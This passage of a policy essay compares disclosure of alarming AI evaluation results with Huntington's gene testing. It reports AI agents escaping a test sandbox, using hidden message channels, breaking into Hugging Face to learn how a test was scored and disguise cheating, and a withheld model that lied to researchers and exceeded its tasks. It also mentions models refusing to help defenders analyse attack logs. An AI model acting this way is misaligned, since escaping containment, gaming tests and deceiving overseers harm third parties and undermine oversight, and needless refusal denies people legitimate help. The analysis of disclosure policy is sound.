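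This is a serious objection, but it applies to some terms more than others. The proposal includes several ways to protect secrets without changing the findings: supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, vetting them, and adding cooling-off periods to their contracts. These should help a developer that is mainly worried about its intellectual property, but not one that is mainly worried about looking bad. Giving the second developer control over the findings would let it take credit for an independent review while keeping the power to delete the bad parts. If evaluators have to make concessions to get access, it seems better to make them on security and scheduling than on editorial control.

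The agreement should also specify when a developer may end an assessment. If a company could end it the day after a bad finding, it could suppress the finding without needing a right to redact. A notice period would help, as would a right for the evaluators to publish what they had found by the time the assessment ended. A Huntington's applicant can withdraw at any time before learning her result, without such conditions, because the result is about her. But when a developer withdraws from an assessment, the risk that the evaluators were investigating may fall mostly on other people.

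## How did developers handle alarming findings in 2026?

Only one of the three state laws was in force in 2026, and it covers few test results, so developers largely decided whom to tell about bad results. Four cases from the second half of the year turned out very differently. OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test. OpenAI later held back a model that had misbehaved in testing. Anthropic published a new attack on one type of encryption. Employees of both companies told a journalist they were worried about unreleased models.

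### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what they could really do. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Some of them got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

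| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an unapproved message channel, and agents had reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | A cybersecurity test was causing suspicious activity, which they decided not to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal system |
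| 6 July | JFrog, which makes the software for that system | Its product had a security flaw |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | An AI agent had broken in, but nobody knew which model it used |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | The test was linked to more unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
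| 28 July | The public | The models had also got into accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed signs of trouble in May and June |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which follows a report in the Wall Street Journal, counts from the attack on 11 July. That count fairly measures how long Hugging Face went without an explanation, but not how long OpenAI withheld one. By OpenAI's account, its staff connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day, so nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what the test had done.

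Hugging Face spent those days investigating with little help. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model the agent used, as Willison notes. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff used a Chinese model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably looking at the same attack.

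The delay was about eight weeks, counting from the first sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed. The team that saw the unapproved messages in late May had important but incomplete information, and the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know the message channel existed. They dealt with what looked like a security problem, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

JFrog, by contrast, heard about the flaw in its software within a day. Security teams have an established practice of reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. OpenAI seems to have had no equally reliable way to get a report of strange model behaviour to the people who could stop a test. In August it admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

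### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2026) called its findings of 21 July preliminary, and some of them needed correcting. It had described one of the models as a "pre-release model", which made it sound like a product customers would soon use. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had since restricted access to it. OpenAI had told the public a day after telling the victim, and that speed seems worth a minor correction.

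Many people wanted more detail than OpenAI was ready to give. According to Fortune (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs the victim, Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

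OpenAI's update of 28 July consisted of seven bullet points. Hugging Face published a 23-page account at about the same time, so for a while the fullest explanation of what OpenAI's models had done came from the company they had attacked. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that each company had details the other lacked or had left out. For example, only OpenAI named the software its agents had exploited. OpenAI also said it would keep notifying the owners of the other affected services directly, which gave priority to the people who needed to act.

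Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the July notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* His view is understandable, because OpenAI was also advertising when it described its own accident as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But that description was useful to anyone who had to defend a network, and a notice written entirely by lawyers would probably have been less informative.

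Days later, on 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had announced the attack, so the incident helped promote the bill but did not inspire it. The bill's reporting duty would apply only to events outside "structured testing". The break-in began inside a structured test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

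OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, five weeks after the first notice. It called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed the signs it had missed in May and June. In the technical report OpenAI wrote that these early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the blog post it wrote "should have". It also announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity.

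Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found one notable omission, the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Anthropic and Meta had meanwhile said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI's admission may have encouraged other developers to disclose such incidents, or pressured them to.

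### The outside review and its terms

OpenAI also let in three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe their terms in unusual detail in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, and each visit changed their report considerably. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

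The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal anything. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' post, but the reviewers had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the post that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". In one of the cuts they marked, OpenAI removed details of how it trained and used the main model, in order to protect its intellectual property.

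These terms are weaker than the editorial control that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments, because OpenAI made the final decision on what to cut. But the review's narrow scope probably hid more than the redactions did. The reviewers were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to fix the problem, and they looked at almost nothing from before July. They therefore could not examine why warnings in May and June had failed to reach the right people, and the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of that failure.

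The review improved the public's understanding of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the models already had a way to produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. That finding is more worrying, and OpenAI's August account largely agrees with it.

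The reviewers were also frank about how far their findings could be trusted. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, thought it often interpreted the behavior of the agents it was studying too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deceived them. Readers need this warning to decide how much weight to give the findings, and a summary without it would have made the work seem more authoritative than it was.

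### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. This is closer to a typical alarming result, because testers found the problem internally and nobody reported harm outside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

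Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Drawing on the Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported more bluntly that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

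Both descriptions leave out what an outsider would need to judge the decision: how often the model misbehaved, in which tests, how serious the worst case was, and where the bar was set. Without the results, readers can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the bar, as OpenAI's remark that it "didn't quite" reach it suggests, or did much worse, as the list in Gangwar's headline suggests.

News reports left it unclear what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) used "shelves," which could mean either. A delay would mean that OpenAI expected to fix the model and release it, which would suggest a less serious problem than a cancellation.

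Specialists had little more information. The next day, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments for journalists from several academics. Asked what OpenAI meant by its concerns about "staying in scope and authorisation", Fazl Barez of Oxford replied that the company had not said publicly. His best guess was that a model should respect the limits on what it may do while it pursues a goal. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

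The academics nonetheless approved of the decision. Barez called it great news and asked for independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called it a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. OpenAI had told the public very little about the problem but still received a fairly warm response, probably because people were reassured that it had found the problem and not released the model.

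On 17 September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI had described models making up information and hiding from testers. The company had also said that it did not think the industry had solved such problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. These admissions may have made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra eleven days later less surprising to people who had read them, but they did not show how the model compared with those OpenAI was willing to release.

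### Two warnings about encryption

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), a computer has checked the proofs. Although these were research results rather than safety-test scores, they raised the same question of how Anthropic should disclose that its model could do something with serious consequences for strangers.

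Few people could read the attack paper and know what to do about it. Its main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The US government's new cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also rely on lattices, so a worried bank might have concluded that it should stop adopting them.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break either standard. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to carry on with the move. Readers thus had expert advice almost as soon as they learned of the attack. The panel presumably saw the results before the public did, which is a mild form of staged disclosure and easy to justify when the delay is short. On 3 December the US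 standards agency, NIST, said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American government bodies issued a much vaguer joint warning, which Matishak and Martin (2026) describe in *Feds*, a report for The Record. AI companies had told the three bodies about recent discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster transition, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments,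 Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that the unpublished discoveries officials had warned about were separate from Anthropic's papers, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The warning concerned encryption that organisations already use, while the papers concern a type that they are moving to.

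The companies took the unpublished discoveries to the government first and gave the public only a general instruction. They had good reason to, because the details are an information hazard that might let anyone who knew them read other people's messages. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. Waiting to warn anyone until every system was safe would therefore have been risky too.

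The warning was also more useful than vague warnings usually are, because network operators could switch from old encryption to an available alternative without knowing exactly what was wrong with it. But officials had not specified which encryption standards the discoveries affect, so the security experts Alspach (2026) consulted for *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* could discuss only the general direction of the threat. An organisation with a limited budget cannot easily tell from this whether to act this month or next year.

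### Staff worries reach Axios

The fourth case involves no announcement. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They told her that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

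More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and good evidence that the worry was common. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the article contains no test results, doesn't identify the models, and gives no dates for the tests. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Both companies replied, but neither gave any results, so readers still could not tell whether a particular model had failed a particular test. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's reply, a sensible point about policy, was that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

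The message became more frightening as it spread. Mills reported that some insiders thought the problem could be solved, but one version of the Axios headline called the models "too powerful to ever release". The same day, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) described the worried employees as terrified, and TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) brought the story to readers of celebrity news. Nobody had given these outlets a figure or an official finding that might have restrained their coverage. The companies had the results and could have published some of them, so they bear part of the responsibility for that coverage.

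The employees may have had good reasons to go to a journalist, especially if they had already raised their concerns internally, though Mills does not say how many had. But this was still a poor way for the public to learn about an alarming finding, because people heard that employees were afraid without being told what they were afraid of.

### How the cases compare

The unpublished encryption discoveries have their own row here, because the companies handled them so differently from Anthropic's papers.

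| Case | Delay | Who heard, in order | Help with interpretation | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About eight weeks from the first sign to the victim; one more day to the public | OpenAI staff, Hugging Face, the public | Little at first; two long reports after five weeks | Demands for detail, a subpoena, a bill in Congress |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | OpenAI staff, the Wall Street Journal, the public | A short statement; outside experts had to guess | Approval, with calls for independent oversight |
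| Anthropic's lattice papers | Unclear | Anthropic, probably the expert panel, the public | An expert assessment at once; NIST's view three days later | Reassurance from specialists |
| Unpublished encryption discoveries | Unclear | The companies, governments, the public in outline | General advice without details | Broad official support, and some confusion |
| Axios report | Unclear | Staff, a journalist, the public | The journalist's account and brief company replies | Alarmed headlines the same day |

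The delay before disclosure is clear only in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI eventually published the dates. Coverage of the other cases generally gives the date of the announcement but not of the finding. Even for Hugging Face, the delay was a day if counted from when OpenAI understood the problem, ten days if counted from the attack, and eight weeks if counted from when someone first noticed something wrong, and a company that wants to look prompt will naturally count from the latest date.

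The order in which people learned of findings also varied. Hugging Face, which had the most at stake in the July attack, learned of OpenAI's role only a day before the public. Governments heard about the unpublished discoveries first because they could organise a response. Journalists heard early in the GPT-6.1 Astra and Axios cases, for no obvious safety reason.

The lattice papers came with the most expert interpretation and caused little alarm, but their news was also milder, because the attack does not break the standards that people rely on. Expert interpretation may therefore not be what kept people calm. The Axios story might have caused alarm even with a full set of test results, and perhaps with good reason. Headlines are also a crude measure of how the public reacted, and none of these sources includes a survey of what readers understood.

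The cases also differ in almost every other way. They include an attack on another company that resembled a crime, a product decision, a mathematical result and a set of opinions. The only developers named are OpenAI and Anthropic. Four such cases can show that a certain failure is possible, such as a warning staying with one team for weeks, but not how common it is or whether a different procedure would have prevented it.

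These are also only the four cases that became public. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own, and journalists were the first to report on GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models. An alarming result that harmed nobody outside the company, and that no employee was willing to talk about, would not be on this list.

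## Could anyone claim a right not to know an AI evaluation result?

Teams may never share some of the alarming results they find, and a developer can avoid others by not running the test. The developer could defend either practice by citing Huntington's clinics, where people may refuse the test or decline to hear the result. That defence works only if someone in the AI case is in the same position as the person at risk of Huntington's.

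In Huntington's testing, the at-risk person asks for the test, controls the result, and will fall ill if it is positive. Under rule 2.7 of the *Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease*, the result belongs to whoever requested the test. That is fair to her because she is both the person asking and the person in danger, but in an AI evaluation these are usually different people.

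| | At-risk person | Developer | Member of the public | Director or head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the test | Yes | Yes | No | Often, on the company's behalf |
| Controls the result | Yes | Yes | No | On the company's behalf |
| Bears the harm | Yes | In part | Yes | Mostly as a member of the public |
| Can prevent the harm | No | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Others rely on them to know | Relatives, to some extent | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

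The model is the thing being tested, but the table leaves it out because the dispute is about which people should hear the result.

### The developer

Formally, the developer looks most like the patient, since it orders the test and owns the result. It also bears some of the harm when things go wrong. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI saying it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the Hugging Face incident. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would be people outside the company.

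In an economic study of Huntington's testing, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) used data from PHAROS, the long study of at-risk adults who had chosen not to learn their status. Many untested people were very optimistic about their risk. Even when examiners were at least 99% confident that people had the disease, those people put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them thought they had no chance. Untested people also made decisions about retirement and money much as people without the gene did.

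In the model that Oster and colleagues built to explain this, untested people enjoy looking forward to a healthy life but suffer later if they made the wrong plans. A positive test ends that enjoyment for good. Someone who declines the test is therefore not making a mistake, and forcing her to take it would leave her worse off.

This argument assumes that the person who enjoys the hope also bears the loss if it is mistaken. Suppose that unnecessary caution causes a loss of Φ and misplaced optimism a loss of Ω. Leaving aside the pleasure of hope, it is best to act as if all is well until the probability of bad news passes Φ/(Φ+Ω), which is 50% when the two losses are equal.

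Oster and colleagues did not apply this to companies, but it is easy to do. Suppose a developer would lose nine times as much by holding back a safe model as by releasing a dangerous one, because other people would bear most of the harm. The threshold would rise to 90%, so the developer would do best for itself by treating the model as safe until it was 90% sure that it wasn't. The pleasure of hope would raise the threshold further. These numbers are invented, but any developer that leaves other people's losses out of its calculation will set the threshold too high. Its ignorance doesn't protect anyone else, and the developer may be to blame for it.

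In law, wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already strongly suspects. Courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

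A developer could meet both conditions if its staff believed that a model could probably help a novice build a weapon, and its executives cancelled the evaluation so that nobody would have the result on file. A court might then treat the company as having known about the capability. A developer that had never thought of the risk would not meet the conditions, nor would one that postponed the test because its specialists were busy. The doctrine matters only where liability depends on what the defendant knew, so it creates no general duty to test. It is also uncertain how a court would apply a rule from a patent case to an AI evaluation.

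Many people at risk of Huntington's also deliberately avoid learning something they think is quite likely. Some philosophers criticise them for it, but the fact they are avoiding is mainly about their own future. A developer that avoids a test is deciding for other people, who don't know there is a choice to make.

Avoiding the test could also make it harder for a developer to reassure people lawfully. The American state laws excuse a misleading reassurance only if it was reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer that had deliberately skipped the relevant test would struggle to show either.

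### Members of the public

Members of the public are closer to the at-risk person in one important way, because they may be the ones who get hurt. They can also have good reason not to want to know an evaluation result, since people who can do nothing about a model's dangerous abilities may get only worry from the news. They are free to avoid the story, and nobody has to send it to them personally.

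But she can't reasonably ask for more than that. A clinic can respect one patient's refusal and still give the next patient his result, because each result is about one person and the counsellor delivers it in private. An alarming AI evaluation result is a single finding that concerns many people. If a water company finds bacteria in the supply, a resident may ignore the notice to boil her water, but she can't stop the company from issuing it, because her neighbours need it and the company can't tell everyone in town except her.

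It would make little difference if most people preferred not to know, because the protocols treat refusal as a personal choice. A majority that refused for everyone would be making that choice for people who wanted the result. When at-risk parents and their adult children disagreed about testing, most representatives of the family organisations sided with the child who wanted to know. This suggests that someone who wants to know should not normally have to give way to someone who doesn't.

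A developer that says the public would rather not know is also guessing, because most people have never said so. It may have a better reason for keeping details secret, such as the risk of misuse, but that reason would apply even if everybody wanted to know.

Sometimes the party in danger is easy to identify, as Hugging Face was in July. In theory, Hugging Face could have told OpenAI that it did not want to know who had attacked it. But its customers kept models and data on its systems and relied on it to find out, so refusing would have affected them too.

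### Directors and safety staff

A director or head of safety may dread a bad result as much as anyone, but other people have given her a job that she can't do without knowing it. If she would rather not know, she can resign, whereas someone who has inherited a gene can't get rid of it.

Company law already expects directors to try to learn about serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to pursue a claim against the directors of an ice-cream maker after its contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety, and the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have one. Safety is just as central to a company that builds powerful AI models, so its directors would be unwise to shield themselves from bad evaluation results.

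The protocols are a poor precedent for executives who want to avoid responsibility by not knowing a result. They keep counsellors from learning a result until shortly before they deliver it, but the laboratory already knows it, and the counsellors learn it in time to do their job.

### When other people can use a result against you

Even without a right not to know, developers have a serious argument for confidentiality. People avoid tests when someone else may use the results against them, so requiring developers to disclose every bad result could leave everyone knowing less. Families with Huntington's have long faced this problem, especially with insurers.

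In *Perceptions of genetic discrimination among people at risk for Huntington's disease*, Bombard, Veenstra and colleagues (2009) surveyed 233 people from affected families at seven Canadian clinics. Some had taken the test and some had not, but none had symptoms. About 40% reported discrimination, most often in insurance (29%), followed by family life (16%) and social life (12%). At work, 7% reported it.

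Carriers who knew their status reported the most discrimination, but people who had taken the test did not report more overall than people who hadn't. Respondents mainly attributed the discrimination to their family history. These are self-reports, and applicants can't always tell why an insurer turned them down. Still, the finding suggests that declining the test offers only limited protection, because an insurer can learn a good deal by asking about family history.

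MacLeod and colleagues also considered family history the major reason for discrimination when they revised the protocols. They added eligibility to adopt to the list of consequences that counsellors should discuss. They also added care of and access to children, because some at-risk parents had faced discrimination after a separation.

Researchers disagree about how common genetic discrimination is. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, a systematic review of many conditions, found that 48% of studies described it as real but rare, 42% documented it and described it as a serious concern, and 9% found no evidence of it. Huntington's disease came up often in the studies that reported the most concern, so it is probably one of the worst cases and a poor guide to genetic testing in general.

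Discrimination could be common without deterring many people from taking the test. Anderson, Eberly and colleagues found in *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease* (2019) that the PHAROS participants mostly had other reasons for staying untested. Insurance mattered more to those who took the test. In *Fear of health insurance loss among individuals at risk for Huntington disease* (2008), Oster, Dorsey and colleagues found that losing health insurance was the greatest concern of the 83 participants who had been tested by then. Of these 83, 41.6% had paid for the test or other care themselves to hide their risk from an insurer or employer, compared with 6.7% of those who stayed untested.

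Among those who took the test, 46.1% of the Americans and none of the Canadians had paid privately. Canada's public health system probably explains much of the difference, but based on the percentages, only about one in ten of the group was Canadian, so the comparison includes very few Canadians.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, which reports Australian interviews about genetic tests for various conditions, one woman said her brother had avoided testing because of his life insurance. But *On the determinants and the role of the payers*, which analyses a survey about willingness to take genetic tests, found that fear of discrimination had no significant effect. People who did not want to know what diseases they might get were about 7% less willing to be tested. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey estimated that removing every practical drawback of Huntington's testing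 would raise uptake only from 5% to 10%.

Fear of insurers seems to deter some people from testing, but to have a larger effect on how others get tested. HDBuzz's *Your DNA Shouldn't Cost You Your Insurance* points out that people who test anonymously may have no result in their medical record, and clinical trials typically need one.

### How the law protects people who test

The main American protection is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, known as GINA, which bars discrimination in health insurance and employment. Besides leaving out life, disability and long-term care insurance, it has two other large gaps, as HDBuzz explains:

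- It does not apply to employers with fewer than 15 staff, or to some government health programmes such as the one for military families.
- It protects healthy people who carry the gene, but not people who already have symptoms.

The last gap matters a great deal in Huntington's disease, because nearly everyone with a full-penetrance result will eventually lose the protection. HDBuzz also cites a 2012 study in which most participants from Huntington's families could not correctly identify what the law covered. Someone who wrongly believes that it covers life insurance may take the test before buying a policy, and then find that no insurer will offer her one.

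Other countries go further. Since 2017, Canada has prohibited discriminatory use of genetic information across goods and services, including life insurance. In Britain, insurers have agreed with the government not to ask for or use predictive test results, except from people who apply for more than £500,000 of life insurance and have taken the Huntington's test. No other condition has such an exception. Insurers worry that people will buy large policies at ordinary prices when they know they will fall ill, and few tests predict illness as reliably as this one.

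Australia's Parliament passed a ban with no such exception on 1 April 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), the ban makes it an offence to solicit or use protected genetic information in life insurance decisions, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026) adds that insurers may not use the fact that an applicant or a relative has had a test or been advised to have one. They may still use diagnosed conditions and symptoms. Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 8 October, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million.

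The government's stated aim was to stop fear about insurance from discouraging people from taking tests. People can still volunteer a result in writing if it helps them, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026). A woman from a Huntington's family can therefore disclose a negative result without carriers having to disclose theirs. It is too early to know whether more people will take the test, but the law requires a review every five years, which may provide some evidence.

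These laws would be a bad model for AI if copied directly. They stop an insurer from using a result against someone who didn't choose her genes and can't change them, whereas a developer chose to build its model and can retrain it, restrict it or not release it. A law that stopped a regulator from using an alarming result against the developer would protect the company at the expense of the people the evaluation was meant to protect.

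### Would developers test less?

The worry about deterrence still applies to developers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. In a separate proposal for embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues add that voluntary reviews may expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that refuse. Developers might also invite reviewers mainly when they expect a good result.

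Written evaluation findings carry a legal risk. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to produce a security consultant's report on what went wrong. An AI developer's lawyers might conclude that any candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit. They might not stop the testing, but they could encourage staff to write less down, keep findings in conversation and avoid clear conclusions. Some Huntington's families did something similar when they paid privately to keep results from insurers.

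There is little direct evidence that developers have reacted this way, partly because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Developers also have stronger reasons to test than most people at risk of Huntington's do. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, and a developer that finds the fault early can fix it. This commercial incentive is weaker for dangers that barely affect paying customers, such as help with biological weapons. If penalties do discourage testing, the effect will probably be largest for the dangers that most threaten outsiders.

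A fine discourages testing if it punishes a bad result, but encourages testing if it punishes harm that a test would have revealed. The American state laws mainly punish companies for failing to publish, report or keep to their frameworks, so a bad result does not bring a fine by itself. Private lawsuits are a more plausible deterrent to testing, because a result on file can show that the company knew about a risk. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces the legal advantage of not testing, but only for a company that already had strong suspicions.

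### How to keep developers testing

Compulsory testing would be the most direct way to stop developers from gaining by refusing an evaluation. It would be wrong for Huntington's disease, where the decision belongs to the person at risk. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey thought forced testing would harm people in Huntington's families, but they also thought it might be right to encourage tests with social value, such as those for HIV. An AI evaluation is closer to an HIV test in this respect, because the result can protect other people.

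Other industries are already subject to compulsory scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that American meat plants may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, that at least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant, and that examiners are continuously present at the largest banks. These examples are good evidence that such rules are practical, though they do not show how much harm the rules prevent. The voluntary EU Code of Practice also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

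A legal duty to test can't ensure that a developer tests well. A company that fears a bad result could choose easy tests or stop as soon as it got a reassuring score. Compulsory testing would therefore need outside evaluators with enough time and access to test thoroughly, and a rule that set only how often to test would achieve much less.

Lawmakers could also protect developers that report a bad result promptly, as US aviation rules protect pilots. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, unless the violation was criminal. The system dates from 1976, so the idea is workable, but a pilot's honest mistake is much less serious than a company's decision about a dangerous model.

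For developers, the protection could prevent plaintiffs from using a report the company made promptly as evidence, while leaving the company liable for whatever it did next. Without that limit, a company could report a dangerous ability, release the model the next day and claim protection for both. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether such a rule would lead AI developers to test more. The legal safe harbour that Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded assessments would instead protect evaluators, by stopping the developer from suing those who keep to the agreed scope.

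A more modest approach limits what the public sees but not what regulators see. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level public summaries, with fuller confidential reports for regulators and trusted evaluators. They argue that confidential reviews make companies less averse to scrutiny and more open with reviewers. The state laws already follow this approach for incident reports and summaries of internal risk.

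This approach has the most support from AI developers' behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026. That shows that competing companies will allow a good deal of scrutiny when they can agree on terms, but not that confidentiality persuaded them. The approach would also leave some of the deterrent in place, because a regulator may still decide that a company's precautions are inadequate, and a court may still demand the documents. The risk of regulatory action is worth accepting, since a regulator that could not act on a bad result would have little reason to see it.

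## How does an evaluation result differ from a gene test result?

A regulator who receives an alarming evaluation result has to decide how far to believe it, which Huntington's counsellors seldom have to do with a gene test result. An AI developer may be able to fix the problem, whereas the counsellors have no treatment to offer. Unlike them, it may also have details that a criminal could use and something to gain if nobody hears the result. These differences affect how long the developer can reasonably wait before telling people and how much it can withhold.

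### How often is the gene test wrong?

The Huntington's test is very good at distinguishing people with the altered gene from people without it, but laboratories disagree surprisingly often about the exact repeat count. *Discrepancies in reporting the CAG repeat lengths for Huntington's disease* (2012) compared counts from local laboratories with those from a central one. Only 4.0% of cases had a clinically significant difference. Most differences were harmless. For example, a patient whose count changes from 44 to 45 will develop the disease either way.

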